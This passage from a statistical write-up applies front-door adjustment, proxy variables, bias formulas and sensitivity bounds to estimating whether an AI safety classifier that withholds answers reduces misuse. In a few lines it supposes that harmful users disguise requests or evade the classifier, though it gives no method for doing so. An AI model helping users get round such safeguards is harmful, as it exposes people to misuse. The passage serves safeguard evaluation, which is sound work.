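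Small errors matter a great deal when the proxies are weak. If 22% of harmful users and 20% of other users used prepaid cards, a one-percentage-point error in a group's share of prepaid users would change the group's implied share of harmful users by 50 percentage points.

The simulations show this instability. In the simulation with a true effect of 0.258, the proxy estimates from 3,000 observations averaged between 0.242 and 0.261, depending on the conditions and estimator. With 1,000 observations, they varied so much that the biased front-door estimate had a slightly lower mean squared error than any of them. One proxy estimator based on an influence function averaged 260 billion before Guo, Wen and Shpitser limited how small its denominators could get.

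### Payment records and investigators' findings

Payment history is a plausible proxy because people planning abuse may prefer payment methods that are hard to trace. It probably doesn't affect what the model writes, but a provider may use it to decide which accounts get extra checks. The first set of conditions allows this for V₁ and the second set allows it for V₂, as long as payment history meets the other requirements for that role.

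If the classifier uses payment history, the first set fails because the proxy then affects withholding directly. The second set allows payment history as V₁, provided it doesn't also affect exposure or have another route to misuse. A provider that uses payment history in its classifier is quite likely to also use it when choosing which accounts to check. Payment history would then be more useful as a covariate, and the analyst would need other proxies.

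Investigators' later findings are more informative about intent but are usually worse proxies. Investigators tend to open a case because of a flag or a block, and they may conclude that a user was malicious because misuse followed. The finding then depends on the mediator in ways that intent doesn't explain. Investigating a random sample would remove the first problem. To avoid the second, investigators would have to judge intent from evidence that the safeguard couldn't have influenced, such as the user's conduct on another service before the request.

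The two proxies must also be independent of each other once intent is fixed. Prepaid cards and disputed payments would probably fail this condition because both depend on a user's country and bank. A payment record and an independent investigation of earlier conduct would make a better pair, although few developers are likely to have both for a large sample.

### How strong hidden intent would have to be

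Without usable proxies, the analyst can ask how far the estimate could be wrong. Glynn and Kashin derived formulas for the bias of front-door and back-door estimates when their assumptions fail. Fosse (2016), in *Front-Door Adjustment*, presents simplified versions for the effect on the exposed (ATT), assuming two kinds of intent and no withheld responses without the safeguard:

front-door bias = D · [P(U = 1 | A = 1) − P(U = 1 | A = 1, M = 0)] − direct effect

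back-door bias = D · [P(U = 1 | A = 1) − P(U = 1 | A = 0)]

Here U = 1 means harmful intent, and D is how much more often users with harmful intent commit misuse than other users when both get an answer. The front-door bias depends on how answered users differ from all exposed users, while the back-door bias depends on how exposed users differ from unexposed ones. If the safeguard has no direct effect on misuse, the front-door estimate is better when the first difference is smaller.

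The formula explains the earlier example in which a useful safeguard appeared to increase misuse by 2.5 points. Harmful users made up 10% of exposed users but only 1.1% of those who got an answer, and D was 49 points. The resulting bias of 0.49 × 8.9 ≈ 4.4 points accounts for the gap between the estimated rise of 2.5 and the true fall of 1.8. An analyst who assumed D = 49 could report that a 5.2-point difference in the share of harmful users would erase the apparent rise. A classifier designed to stop harmful requests could easily create that difference, so the analyst should not conclude that the safeguard increases misuse.

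Now suppose the estimate is a 2-point fall among exposed users, with a 95% interval from 3 points to 1 point. The system answered half of their requests, and the analyst assumes that 20% of them are harmful. Hidden intent could produce a false benefit only if harmful users got through more often than others, perhaps because they disguised their requests. The analyst could report how many of the answered users would have to be harmful:

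| Assumed value of D | Share that makes the interval reach zero | Share that makes the estimate zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% | 40% |
| 25 points | 24% | 28% |
| 50 points | 22% | 24% |

If D is 50 points, the estimated benefit disappears when harmful users make up 24% of answered users instead of 20%, and becomes an increase in misuse at any higher share. If D is 10 points, the benefit disappears only if every harmful user gets an answer. Recorded data can help readers judge how plausible these thresholds are. For example, if the share of accounts with disputed payments differs by only one point between answered users and all exposed users, the share of harmful users would have to differ by four times as much to reach the 24% threshold.

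Thoemmes and Kim provide a similar analysis for linear models by adding an imaginary variable and fixing the strength of its effects. They applied it to data on 935 Korean students, with confidence in mathematics as the exposure, hours of study as the mediator and test scores as the outcome. The standardized front-door estimate was 0.075. It lost statistical significance when they assumed that hidden causes created an association above about 0.1 between study time and scores, or above 0.2 between confidence and study time. Even mild confounding of the mediator would make the result uncertain.

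They also found that complete mediation mattered most in their comparison with simple regression. When it held, the front-door estimate did at least as well as regression in 67% of the cases they considered, up from 27%. If there was also no hidden cause linking the mediator and outcome, the figure rose to 90%.

*The Front-door Criterion in the Potential Outcome Framework* (Chen, 2024) argues that front-door adjustment can be useful without meeting every assumption. If exposure also has a direct effect on the outcome, the method can still estimate the effect through the mediator. This argument does not help when intent affects withholding.

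### Bounds on the effect

An analyst who can't choose a value for the bias may be able to set an upper limit on its size. For bias from a hidden common cause of the mediator and outcome, *MediPFN* (2026) extends the confidence interval in each direction by the largest bias the analyst considers possible. In one simulated dataset, a limit of 0.332 widened the interval from 0.924–1.859 to 0.592–2.191. The wider interval still excluded zero, so confounding of that strength would not have changed the sign of the effect.

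Existing bounds often account for only some of the confounding that unmeasured intent can cause. *MediPFN* does not allow for hidden causes of exposure. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) requires only two assumed quantities and no particular model, but it also covers only hidden causes of the mediator and outcome. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) allows hidden causes of exposure and outcome but not of the mediator. Intent can affect all three, so a developer can't apply any of these bounds to an ordinary safeguard log without a further assumption. If the developer assigned the safeguard at random, the 2016 bounds could help separate the effect of withholding responses from other effects such as deterrence.

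Glynn and Kashin point out that comparing the front-door and back-door biases can sometimes tighten the bounds on an effect. In the log where withholding depends on intent, the true reduction in misuse is 16.1 points. In the raw comparison, misuse is 1.4 points lower among exposed users, and the front-door estimate is a 7.8-point reduction. An analyst with good reason to believe that both understate the benefit could report a reduction of at least 7.8 points, before allowing for sampling error. But if skilled attackers evade the classifier more often than ordinary users do, the front-door estimate may overstate the benefit, and the analyst could no longer safely report 7.8 points as a minimum.
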